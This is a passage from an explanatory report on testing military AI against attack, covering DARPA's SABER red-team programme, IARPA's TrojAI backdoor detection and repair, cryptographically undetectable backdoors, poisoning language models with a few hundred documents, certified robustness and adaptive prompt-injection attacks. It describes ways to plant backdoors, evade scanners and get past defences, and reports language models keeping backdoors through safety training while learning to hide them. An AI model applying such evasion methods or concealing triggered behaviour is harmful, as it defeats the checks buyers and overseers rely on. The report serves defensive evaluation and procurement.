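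Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such patterns do not pose a serious threat to overhead detectors with current methods, but their experiment is too weak to support that. They mostly skipped the random variations meant to prepare a pattern for the field, though the one pattern they trained at different sizes did no better. They also used an attack that creates false detections and distracts the model from nearby objects, which was poorly suited to hiding the Jeep underneath. Du and colleagues, by contrast, trained their patterns on photographs of the test sites and at roughly the right size.

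An enemy could do most of that preparation too, since it can photograph its own vehicles on its own ground. It may have more trouble getting the model. Both teams had complete knowledge of the detectors they designed their patterns against, while an enemy would have to steal that knowledge, guess it or approximate the detector with a copy. Neither experiment involved a military detector, a second kind of sensor or a crew.

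### From GARD to SABER

An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began around 2020 and concentrated on defences. Its researchers built Armory, software for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and used MITRE's photographs of printed patterns as a benchmark. GARD also helped pay for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the software library that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patterns. These tools made results easier to compare, but most of the work used stored data.

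DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a programme that tests attacks on AI outdoors and does not cover defence. The programme aims to build a model AI red team that can test ground vehicles and drones likely to enter service within one to three years. Companies develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and research centres, then uses the toolkit against vehicles that other research groups supply.

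| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Red team's aim | Reduce its average speed towards a goal | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Daylight and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Daylight camera, possibly thermal |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

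The ground vehicle is a much harder target than a detector with one camera because it has several kinds of sensors. A printed sheet that hides a boulder from a daylight camera doesn't hide it from the lidar, which still measures a solid object. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) therefore tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors. But a ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the red team can guess where to put things, whereas a drone can approach from any direction.

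The SABER programme combines four kinds of attack: physical objects, attacks calculated against the model, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides by the programme's manager, marks eight places to attack, from the scenery captured in training data to the feed of sensor readings to the model. The red team may break into a computer to steal the model's weights and use them to design a better adversarial pattern. It may also alter the weights so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyber attack.

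The solicitation describes an attack that testing on a range could miss. An attacker gains access to the data that developers use to retrain a vehicle's model, and corrupts it so that the model performs badly in one environment but well on the range. The programme will test this kind of poisoning, but DARPA does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on the corrupted data, so the attack can fail, as it might in war.

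### How much the attackers know

The solicitation says the red team will get no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. DARPA later told bidders that it would try four levels of access: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box, which presumably means attackers can't even query the model. Comparing these levels may be the most useful part of the programme for buyers, because it would measure how much protection they get from keeping a model secret.

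Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the later ones use tools built for the programme. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to one. DARPA wants R to rise above the baseline by 10%, 20% and then 40%.

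Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack, so that P is 0.6. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and with T and C both at 0.5, R is about 1.8. The red team could reach the 40% target by slowing the vehicle to about 7 kilometres an hour, or by using an attack that is no stronger but takes a fifth of the time and money. Both improvements would matter in a war, since a cheap attack can be put on every truck. But a programme manager who saw only the score could not tell which the red team had achieved, so the speeds need to be reported separately.

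### Money, but no public results

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, but the contracts came later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The known awards total about $12.6 million.

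DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The plan puts the first exercise in months 5 to 13 of a 24-month programme. If the programme started in February 2026, that exercise began around June and will run until about February 2027, and the drone exercise will finish near the end of 2027. Even then the public may learn little, because the exercises require Secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

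The lack of results matters because the programme was meant to fill several gaps. Besides the missing certification for AI red teams, Bastian's slides list the lack of a test ground where they can combine digital, cyber and physical attacks. The intended users of SABER's work include the operational test office, Cyber Command and the Army's Threat Systems Management Office, so its methods could be used in acquisition tests even if its findings stay secret.

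### Could a state do better?

One reason to doubt published attacks is that a drone gets many looks at its target. If a pattern hides a tank in 90% of looks, the tank stays hidden through ten independent looks only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the real figure would be higher, but a drone can make its looks more independent by circling, changing height or adding a thermal camera. Hartnett and colleagues also point out that a calculated pattern has to work better than simpler deceptions such as ordinary camouflage, which need no knowledge of the model.

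The solicitation says that earlier research gives "a large upper bound" on how well attacks might work. That is reasonable for a single pattern, because researchers usually control the images and know the model, but not for everything an enemy could do. Academic teams seldom break into a supplier's network or jam a radio link, and Hartnett and colleagues made their patterns on one desktop computer. A state could spend years on the problem, test hundreds of designs on its own vehicles, and change them after each failure.

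In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine attacks to cause real harm. The strength of a combination depends on whether the enemy needs one attack to succeed or all of them. If three attacks each have an independent 30% chance of success, an enemy that needs only one succeeds about 66% of the time. An enemy that needs all three in sequence, such as stealing the model's weights, designing a pattern with them and then jamming the thermal camera, succeeds less than 3% of the time. A state can improve those odds by working patiently on each step, but every added step still makes the whole attack less likely to succeed.

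Jamming combined with a visual pattern designed to fool the AI looks like the most dangerous attack. SABER's drone exercise assumes an enemy who jams the link to the human operator, leaving the drone to finish its mission with its own AI. Even a pattern that a person would easily spot could then work, because it only has to fool the model.

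## Can a purchased model be checked for a hidden backdoor?

Unlike the evasion attacks in those field tests, which target a finished model, a backdoor is already in the model when it is delivered. Ordinary test pictures won't reveal it unless they happen to contain the trigger, such as the orange triangle on the side of a tank.

Much of the public evidence on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA started the programme in 2020 because it wanted software that could detect backdoors quickly and accurately before a model was put to use. TrojAI assumed that an outside company builds the model and the buyer has to check it on arrival, a situation familiar to military buyers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the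 programme's final report, describes what it achieved.

### Making models with known backdoors

To score a detector, testers need to know which models have backdoors, so the TrojAI test teams trained 19,264 models of their own, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. NIST scored the detectors. The lead contractors that built them were Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International (IARPA, 2024).

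In the early rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon to some of the signs and gave those pictures a false label. They also put the polygon on other types of sign but kept the correct label, so that the model learned to change its answer for one type only. Some later triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, and others were a colour filter over the whole picture. Some backdoors in object detectors deleted the box around an object, which is what an enemy would want the drone's model to do.

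A trigger can also be a movement. In one simulation, a wheeled robot drove to its target and avoided an obstacle, but drove at the obstacle instead when other moving objects flanked or tailed it.

The models also had to be accurate, because a detector can mistake the odd errors of a badly trained clean model for signs of a backdoor. The testers tried to make the models resistant to adversarial patterns for the same reason.

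NIST published some models for the contractors to learn from and withheld the rest for testing. Contractors submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, at most about once every 12 hours, and NIST ran them on the withheld models without a network connection. The programme's goal was an automatic tool, and contractors who had the test models could have solved the problem by hand. Over time NIST released fewer examples, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

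The main measure became the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Looking for tampering in the weights

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical signs of tampering without running the model. An analyst collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and measures of how the weights vary together. The analyst trains a standard classifier to recognize which combinations of statistics are associated with backdoors, then computes the same statistics for the purchased model. The classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

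Inspecting a model's weights can reveal a backdoor because a backdoor changes them. A trigger that works on every image has to push very different images into one class, so the final layer tends to build up unusually large positive weights for that class. One TrojAI team added up the weights for each class and checked whether one total stood out.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes another simple method, which applies a linear classifier to a model's weights and needs no knowledge of the trigger. The version that Reese and colleagues describe selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones.

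One problem with the method is that two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th weight in the other. Sorting the weights by size within each block helps, raising the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one group of traffic-sign models.

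Weight analysis is fast. One detector scanned all the models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. Weight analysis does worse on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes to the weights.

### Searching for the trigger

In *trigger inversion*, a tester runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the drone's model, the tester would adjust a patch on clean pictures of tanks until the model no longer detects them, using the same pixel-by-pixel search as an evasion attack.

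If the pattern has few limits, this search will find one that fools almost any model. A planted trigger is usually smaller, easier to find or effective on more pictures than these other patterns. The detector therefore measures these properties, and often uses a classifier trained on known models to decide whether the patterns look planted.

The search is slow because the tester doesn't know which class the attacker chose. One method, K-Arm, concentrates on the classes where the patch is shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier scanners. Object detectors take even longer to scan because a single picture can contain thousands of candidate boxes. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a 10-minute limit. A TrojAI team reduced this to a few hundred seconds by briefly trying to change all the boxes, then continuing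 only with those that responded most.

Language models need a different approach because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be adjusted in small steps. A method called BAIT looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will often assign unusually high probability to the rest of it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start and checks whether such a sentence follows.

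### How well did the detectors do?

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no result for that method in that round.

| Round | Withheld test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
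| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant to the drone. Weight analysis and trigger inversion both did well in 2022, when the models used two designs and one set of pictures. The 2023 round had more varied models and pictures. In that round, trigger inversion still did well, but weight analysis fell to 0.75 and the linear method did little better than guessing.

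The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks because there were only 12 test models, and their backdoors produced fixed text that was easy to find. One model had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" so thoroughly that it supplied the last two words whenever it was given the first. The testers later built subtler backdoors, including one that made a model answer correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which leaves far too many possibilities to search.

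Detectors also tended to work best on the kind of model they were built for. NIST ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three rounds. One team's detectors did well on models from their own round and poorly on those from the other two, while another team's detectors became more general with each round.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to escape detection. One group of TrojAI researchers created GRASP, a way of training the backdoor so that small changes to the input give the search less guidance towards the trigger. GRASP got past these inversion methods without making the backdoor less effective. A saboteur at a supplier could likewise test a backdoor against the published detectors before delivering the model.

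### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some clean models had weaknesses that behaved like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them *natural trojans*. They arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data, for example by associating cows with grass. The drone's model might learn to recognise tanks partly by the muddy tracks behind them, and then miss a tank on a concrete road.

Natural trojans caused many false alarms, because inversion finds a small pattern that changes the model's answer whether or not someone planted it. A method called Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. It compares the internal features that the pattern changes with those that normally distinguish the original class from the class the pattern produces. If the two sets of features largely match, the trojan is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray to one earlier scanner improved its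 accuracy by 17–41%. Reese and colleagues consider natural trojans in language models generally harder to detect than planted ones.

Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the buyer wants to know. An enemy who discovers that a certain pattern hides tanks will use it whatever its origin, so the alarm is correct for the drone's crew. The difference matters to the buyer's lawyers, because a planted backdoor is sabotage and a natural one is a defect. A scan can't establish anyone's intent, so the contract should require the supplier to fix both.

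### Can the buyer repair the model?

Throwing away an expensive model is unattractive, so from 2022 TrojAI also worked on removing backdoors. The testers scored repairs with a measure called *fidelity*:

F = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A is the attack success rate and C is the accuracy on clean data, with 0 marking values before the repair and 1 marking values after it. If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

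Repair worked fairly well on image classifiers. The best reported method scored at least 0.94, whereas removing suspicious weights scored only 0.52 and left clean models with 51% accuracy. The best method compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects activity that looks wrong. The attack then worked about 7% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 95%. But the method had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half with backdoors, and the test included only 24 models.

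Results on language models were much worse. On the late-2024 leaderboard, the top entry left the trigger working about 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing. The fidelity scores understated this failure because they also included clean models, which the formula counts as if their backdoors had been fully removed.

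Later methods may be better. In Anti-BAD, a repair contest that began in November 2025, the winning entry reportedly got a higher overall score than models trained on clean data. But a high average doesn't prove that a particular model is clean. Reese and colleagues warn that part of a backdoor may survive any repair, and cite experiments in which language models kept their backdoors through safety training. In some of those experiments, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

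### Could a scan decide whether to accept a model?

A detector that does well in a contest can still be a poor basis for rejecting a delivery, because real backdoors are probably rare. If 1% of 10,000 purchased models have backdoors, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
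| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, have a backdoor. If half of all the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95% of those flagged would have one. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would mostly be turning away honest suppliers.

A pass is more useful, because only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But this assumes that the detector catches real backdoors as often as those in the test, and a capable attacker would try to build one that it misses.

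Nobody knows what share of military models have backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, but weapons suppliers are more tempting targets than the hobbyists who upload many of those models. If 0.1% of military models had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of flagged models would have one.

The buyer would also need to know the detector's false-alarm rate, which the AUC doesn't give. That rate depends on how suspicious a model must look before the detector flags it, and measuring the rate takes many clean models. The network-traffic round had 48 test models, about half of them clean, so one false alarm would have changed the rate by about four percentage points.

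A suspicious scan result is therefore a better reason to investigate a model than to reject it. Fast weight analysis could pick out suspicious models, and trigger inversion could then look for a trigger pattern. Testers could print any pattern they found, put it on a tank and fly the drone past. If the drone's model stopped detecting the tank, the programme would have evidence that the supplier could reproduce and would struggle to dismiss.

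### Weights and models for comparison

Weight analysis requires access to the model's weights, as do inversion methods that calculate how to adjust each pixel. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a defence communications association, that the researchers had assumed they would have this access. A buyer has to secure it in the purchase contract. BAIT can work using only a model's outputs, and its developers also tested it on three closed OpenAI models in which they had planted backdoors.

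Weight analysis also needs examples of clean and backdoored models similar to the one being bought. Simple TrojAI image models each took 5 to 10 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor. Training 300 of them would take 1,500 to 3,000 processor-hours, which a weapons programme could afford. A realistic set for the drone would also require the supplier's network design and suitable training images. Training hundreds of large language models for comparison would be impractical for most buyers.

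A backdoor is easier to find if the supplier further trained a public model. The analyst can subtract the public model's weights and look for tampering in the difference. In the August 2022 object-detection round, the linear method's AUC was 0.96 with this step and 0.90 without it. But if the backdoor was already in the public model, subtraction could remove the evidence.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

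Better scanners won't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test will detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" bases its most general construction on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. An ordinary input has no valid signature, so the model behaves normally. To use the backdoor, the attacker makes tiny changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. The proof assumes that forgery would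 take an impractical amount of computation, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

A tester with the weights might spot the signature checker, so Goldwasser and her co-authors also built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and training data. These work for certain simple learning methods that use randomly chosen features. The attacker draws the features from a subtly altered distribution. To distinguish it from the unaltered one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

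This second result applies more narrowly, because the attacker has to control the random choices made in training and the proof covers only simple networks, not the deep ones used in modern object detectors or language models. It doesn't show that every backdoor made by poisoning data can be hidden this way, and TrojAI found many that could not. But it rules out a scanner that can guarantee a model is clean regardless of its type or who trained it.

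Repair might still work where detection fails, because a buyer could repair every model without first proving that it has a backdoor. Repair makes clean models somewhat less accurate. Reese and colleagues say that work by Goldwasser and others encouraged TrojAI's move towards repair.

### A few hundred documents

If scanning a model can't settle whether it has a backdoor, the buyer could inspect the training data, but an attacker needs to change very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Their main backdoor made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, which is a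 simpler task than making it produce convincing false reports of enemy positions.

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant, a larger training set gives little protection and makes the poison harder to find. Earlier studies had usually described the attack as a share of the data. Reese and colleagues cite one in which poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data produced effects that survived later training for three of four attack goals. For a model trained on a billion documents, 0.1% would be a million documents, so an attacker who needed only 250 would have far less to do. A separate experiment is needed to find out whether a similar number of pictures would be enough to poison the drone's detector.

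Inspecting the data would also miss an attacker who edits the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe a technique that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions to plant backdoors in language models with up to 6 billion parameters, often with success rates near 100%.

### What a defence buyer could require now

The Pentagon's rules don't make a backdoor scan a condition of purchase, though a scan could help a programme meet the requirement in Manual 5000.101 to test for data poisoning. A programme that chooses to scan its models doesn't have to publish the result. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated AI red team or certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems.

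Some checks would be practical to require in the drone's contract. The buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design, which should expose a backdoor built into the architecture, and scan the model file for malicious code. It can run weight analysis on every monthly update, and run the slower search for triggers only on the first delivery and on updates that look suspicious. That search should include triggers that delete detection boxes, because a scanner that only looks for one object mislabelled as another could miss a trigger that makes the detector overlook a tank.

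The buyer gets stronger protection by training the final model itself, using its own computers and random choices. This removes the control over training that the strongest undetectable backdoors depend on. But it costs more and requires engineers many programmes don't have, and a few hundred poisoned examples in the data could still create a backdoor.

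## Can robustness to attack be made a pass mark?

A buyer who wants the right to reject a fragile model needs a measurable requirement in the contract. "The model shall resist adversarial attack" is too vague, because the supplier and the buyer could run different attacks and get opposite results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) argues that any requirement has to become a specific claim before anyone can judge the evidence for it. A claim about robustness to attack has to state at least what the testers will measure and what the attacker may do.

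### Counting what survives

Suppose testers have 100 pictures, each showing one armoured vehicle, and the drone's image model finds 95 of them. Its *clean accuracy* is 95%. (This is the same as recall when every picture contains a vehicle.) The testers then attack the 95 pictures that the model got right, and it still finds the vehicle in 60. Its *robust accuracy* is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The *attack success rate* is 35 out of 95, or about 37%, because it counts only the pictures that the model got right before the attack.

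Both results depend on the *attack budget*, which limits how much of the picture the attacker may change, how long the attacker has and how many queries it may make. A *certified radius* is the size of change to a particular picture within which a mathematical proof guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, whatever the attacker's method.

A contract should set a minimum for robust accuracy rather than a maximum for attack success, because a supplier can lower attack success by making the model worse. A model that finds 70 vehicles normally and 60 under attack has an attack success rate of only 14%. Yet it finds no more vehicles under attack than the original model, and 25 fewer when there is no attack.

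The contract also has to limit false alarms, since a model that labelled every object a tank would rarely miss a real one. For this reason, *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for detectors that find cars from the air, reports average precision as well as the detector's confidence in real cars.

A pass mark should also specify the detector's confidence threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), attacks on one detector succeeded about 4% of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and 77% of the time at 0.4. A low threshold keeps low-confidence detections but usually lets in more false alarms. A supplier could therefore pass the robustness test at one threshold and the false-alarm test at another.

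*AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that look for missing people from the air, avoids this by fixing each threshold in advance, as a crew would before a mission. It pairs the main results with a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It also warns that scores from three vendors' own evaluation code aren't comparable, and that a buyer has no way to know this. The buyer should run the same evaluation code on every model.

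### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate would end the argument about which attacks to try. One way to get one is *randomised smoothing*, which works by voting. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random static to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

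R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, and σ is the standard deviation of the static, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. p_A is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

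Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model answers "vehicle" on 90% of noisy copies and "no vehicle" on the other 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the model answers "vehicle" on 99% of copies, R rises to 1.16.

The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old. In the worst case, where the model loses votes as fast as possible, a change of size *d* cuts the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − *d*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the 90% example, a change of 0.3 cuts the share to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 cuts it to half, where the vote could flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

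To measure the size of a change, they square the change in each pixel value, add the squares and take the square root. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs:

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate at this radius | Accuracy of the same model with no attack |
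|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Newer models may well do better, but a tarpaulin makes a much larger change to the picture. Suppose it covers 40 by 40 pixels of the drone's picture, which is 4,800 values at three colour values per pixel. Changing each value by only a fifth of its range is a change of size 14 (0.2 × √4,800), more than 20 times the radius in the 90% example.

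Adding more static can't close the gap. The computer has to estimate p_A from a sample, and even if all of 100,000 noisy copies produced the same answer, it could certify a radius of only about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. A radius of 14 would need static with a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white, which would hide the picture. A sharper camera doesn't help much either. Higher-resolution pictures can tolerate more static, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but the tarpaulin also covers more pixels.

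If the model classifies an inflatable decoy as a real tank, smoothing may certify that wrong answer, because the proof covers only whether the answer is stable. The certificate also doesn't cover a jammer that cuts the video link, because the jammer doesn't alter the pixels.

Defences built by training on attacked pictures have a similar limit, though without the proof. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) warned that this training protects a model only against the kinds of change its developers chose to measure.

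Other mathematical methods analyze the network directly and can prove whether a harmful change exists, but they are hard to apply to large models. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing of AI cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. It also says that vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and presents these methods as a complement to physical testing. Certification could still suit a small component with a few well-defined inputs, such as a network that decides when to switch from the camera to a backup sensor.

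### What 300 trials without a failure leave open

Most acceptance tests rely on statistics instead of proofs. A system that fails 1% of random trials would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees no failures in 300 random trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

But this rate applies only to trials chosen at random in the same way. Suppose a panel has 20 patches, each in one of four colours, and exactly one of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible designs hides a tank from the model. Random testing would almost certainly miss it. But if the model's confidence score falls slightly whenever a patch has the right colour, an attacker who can see the score can work through the patches one at a time and find the design in at most 80 tries. Real models don't give such clear feedback, but calculated attacks use the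 same kind.

The margin of error on robust accuracy has the same limitation. If a model under attack finds 60 of 100 vehicles, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of pictures, but not for a better attacker or for retraining. *AegisBench* tests additional training runs separately because its intervals reflect only variation in the test pictures. A drone that receives a new model every month needs that check too.

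If testers count a vehicle as found only when the model detects it under every attack, adding an attack can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Suppose another attack hides 20 of the 95 vehicles, including 10 that the model still detected under the original attack. Robust accuracy then falls from 60% to 50%. Any score from a finite set of attacks is therefore an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, on the same pictures, against an opponent who can use those attacks and others.

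### Defences that passed until someone studied them

A defence can perform far better on a fixed test than against a determined opponent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, often after running a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search.

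Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated methods that proposed inputs, scored the results and varied the most promising inputs. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that try to keep the model focused on the user's real request had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but let through more than 95% of the tailored ones. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, and the participants succeeded in every scenario where the researchers compared them with fixed attacks.

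These results show that the defences can fail but not how much effort an enemy would need. The researchers gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. They also used different tests for different defences, so their success rates can't be used to rank products.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. On one small language model, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On another model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones, so a buyer who relied on the fixed scores could choose the wrong product.

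A pass mark of zero successful attacks would currently reject every leading language model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. They succeeded against all 13 models. But attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and those that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, while the reverse was less likely. Such a contest can therefore help a buyer choose between models even when none passes.

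The evidence applies only partly to the drone's image model. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple automated searches break image defences more reliably than people do, but skilled people still outperform automated attacks on language models. Testing the image model therefore depends mostly on good software, while testing the language model at headquarters also requires inventive people. Attacks on images also tend to be less effective in the physical world, as the field tests with printed patterns showed.

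### The Pentagon's measuring tools

The Pentagon has been building shared software for these measurements through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). The programme, run by the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), aims to give testers across the department compatible tools. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* explains that military programmes had each been developing their own tools, with little assurance that these were mature or would work together.

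CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists several of the tools, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory, both of which DARPA's GARD programme supported. The Natural Robustness Toolkit simulates realistic changes in what a sensor sees. Testers should report its results separately, because a model that performs well in fog may still fail against a pattern calculated to fool it.

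The JATIC tool closest to an acceptance test is HEART, which IBM developed with the programme for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. HEART offers a selection of white-box and black-box attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which vary in how they change the input and whether someone could carry them out physically. It uses a common format so testers can combine it with other JATIC tools, records details of each assessment, and has an app for people who write little code.

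These features make it practical to repeat the same test on every model update. But the underlying toolbox is open source, so a supplier can run the attacks itself and adjust its model until it passes. DARPA (2021) describes a related problem in research, where developers often believed that a defence would work against a range of attacks but then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly. The agency's GARD toolkit therefore included simple sample defences from Google for self-study.

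JATIC supplies ways to measure robustness but apparently no minimum score. No public Pentagon contract or requirement seems to state a numerical threshold for robustness to adversarial attack, though classified ones may. DoD's Manual 5000.101 leaves each programme to set any pass mark, and the numerical targets in DARPA's SABER programme are for the red team's performance rather than the weapon's.

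Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It recommends standard thresholds during procurement and red-teaming before deployment. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that organisations in general have no standard method for evaluating the adversarial robustness of the models they buy, and that vendors' published benchmarks can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

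### Three ways to write the requirement

A programme could set its own pass mark in at least three ways. These draft clauses for the drone use invented numbers.

| Form | Draft clause |
|---|---|
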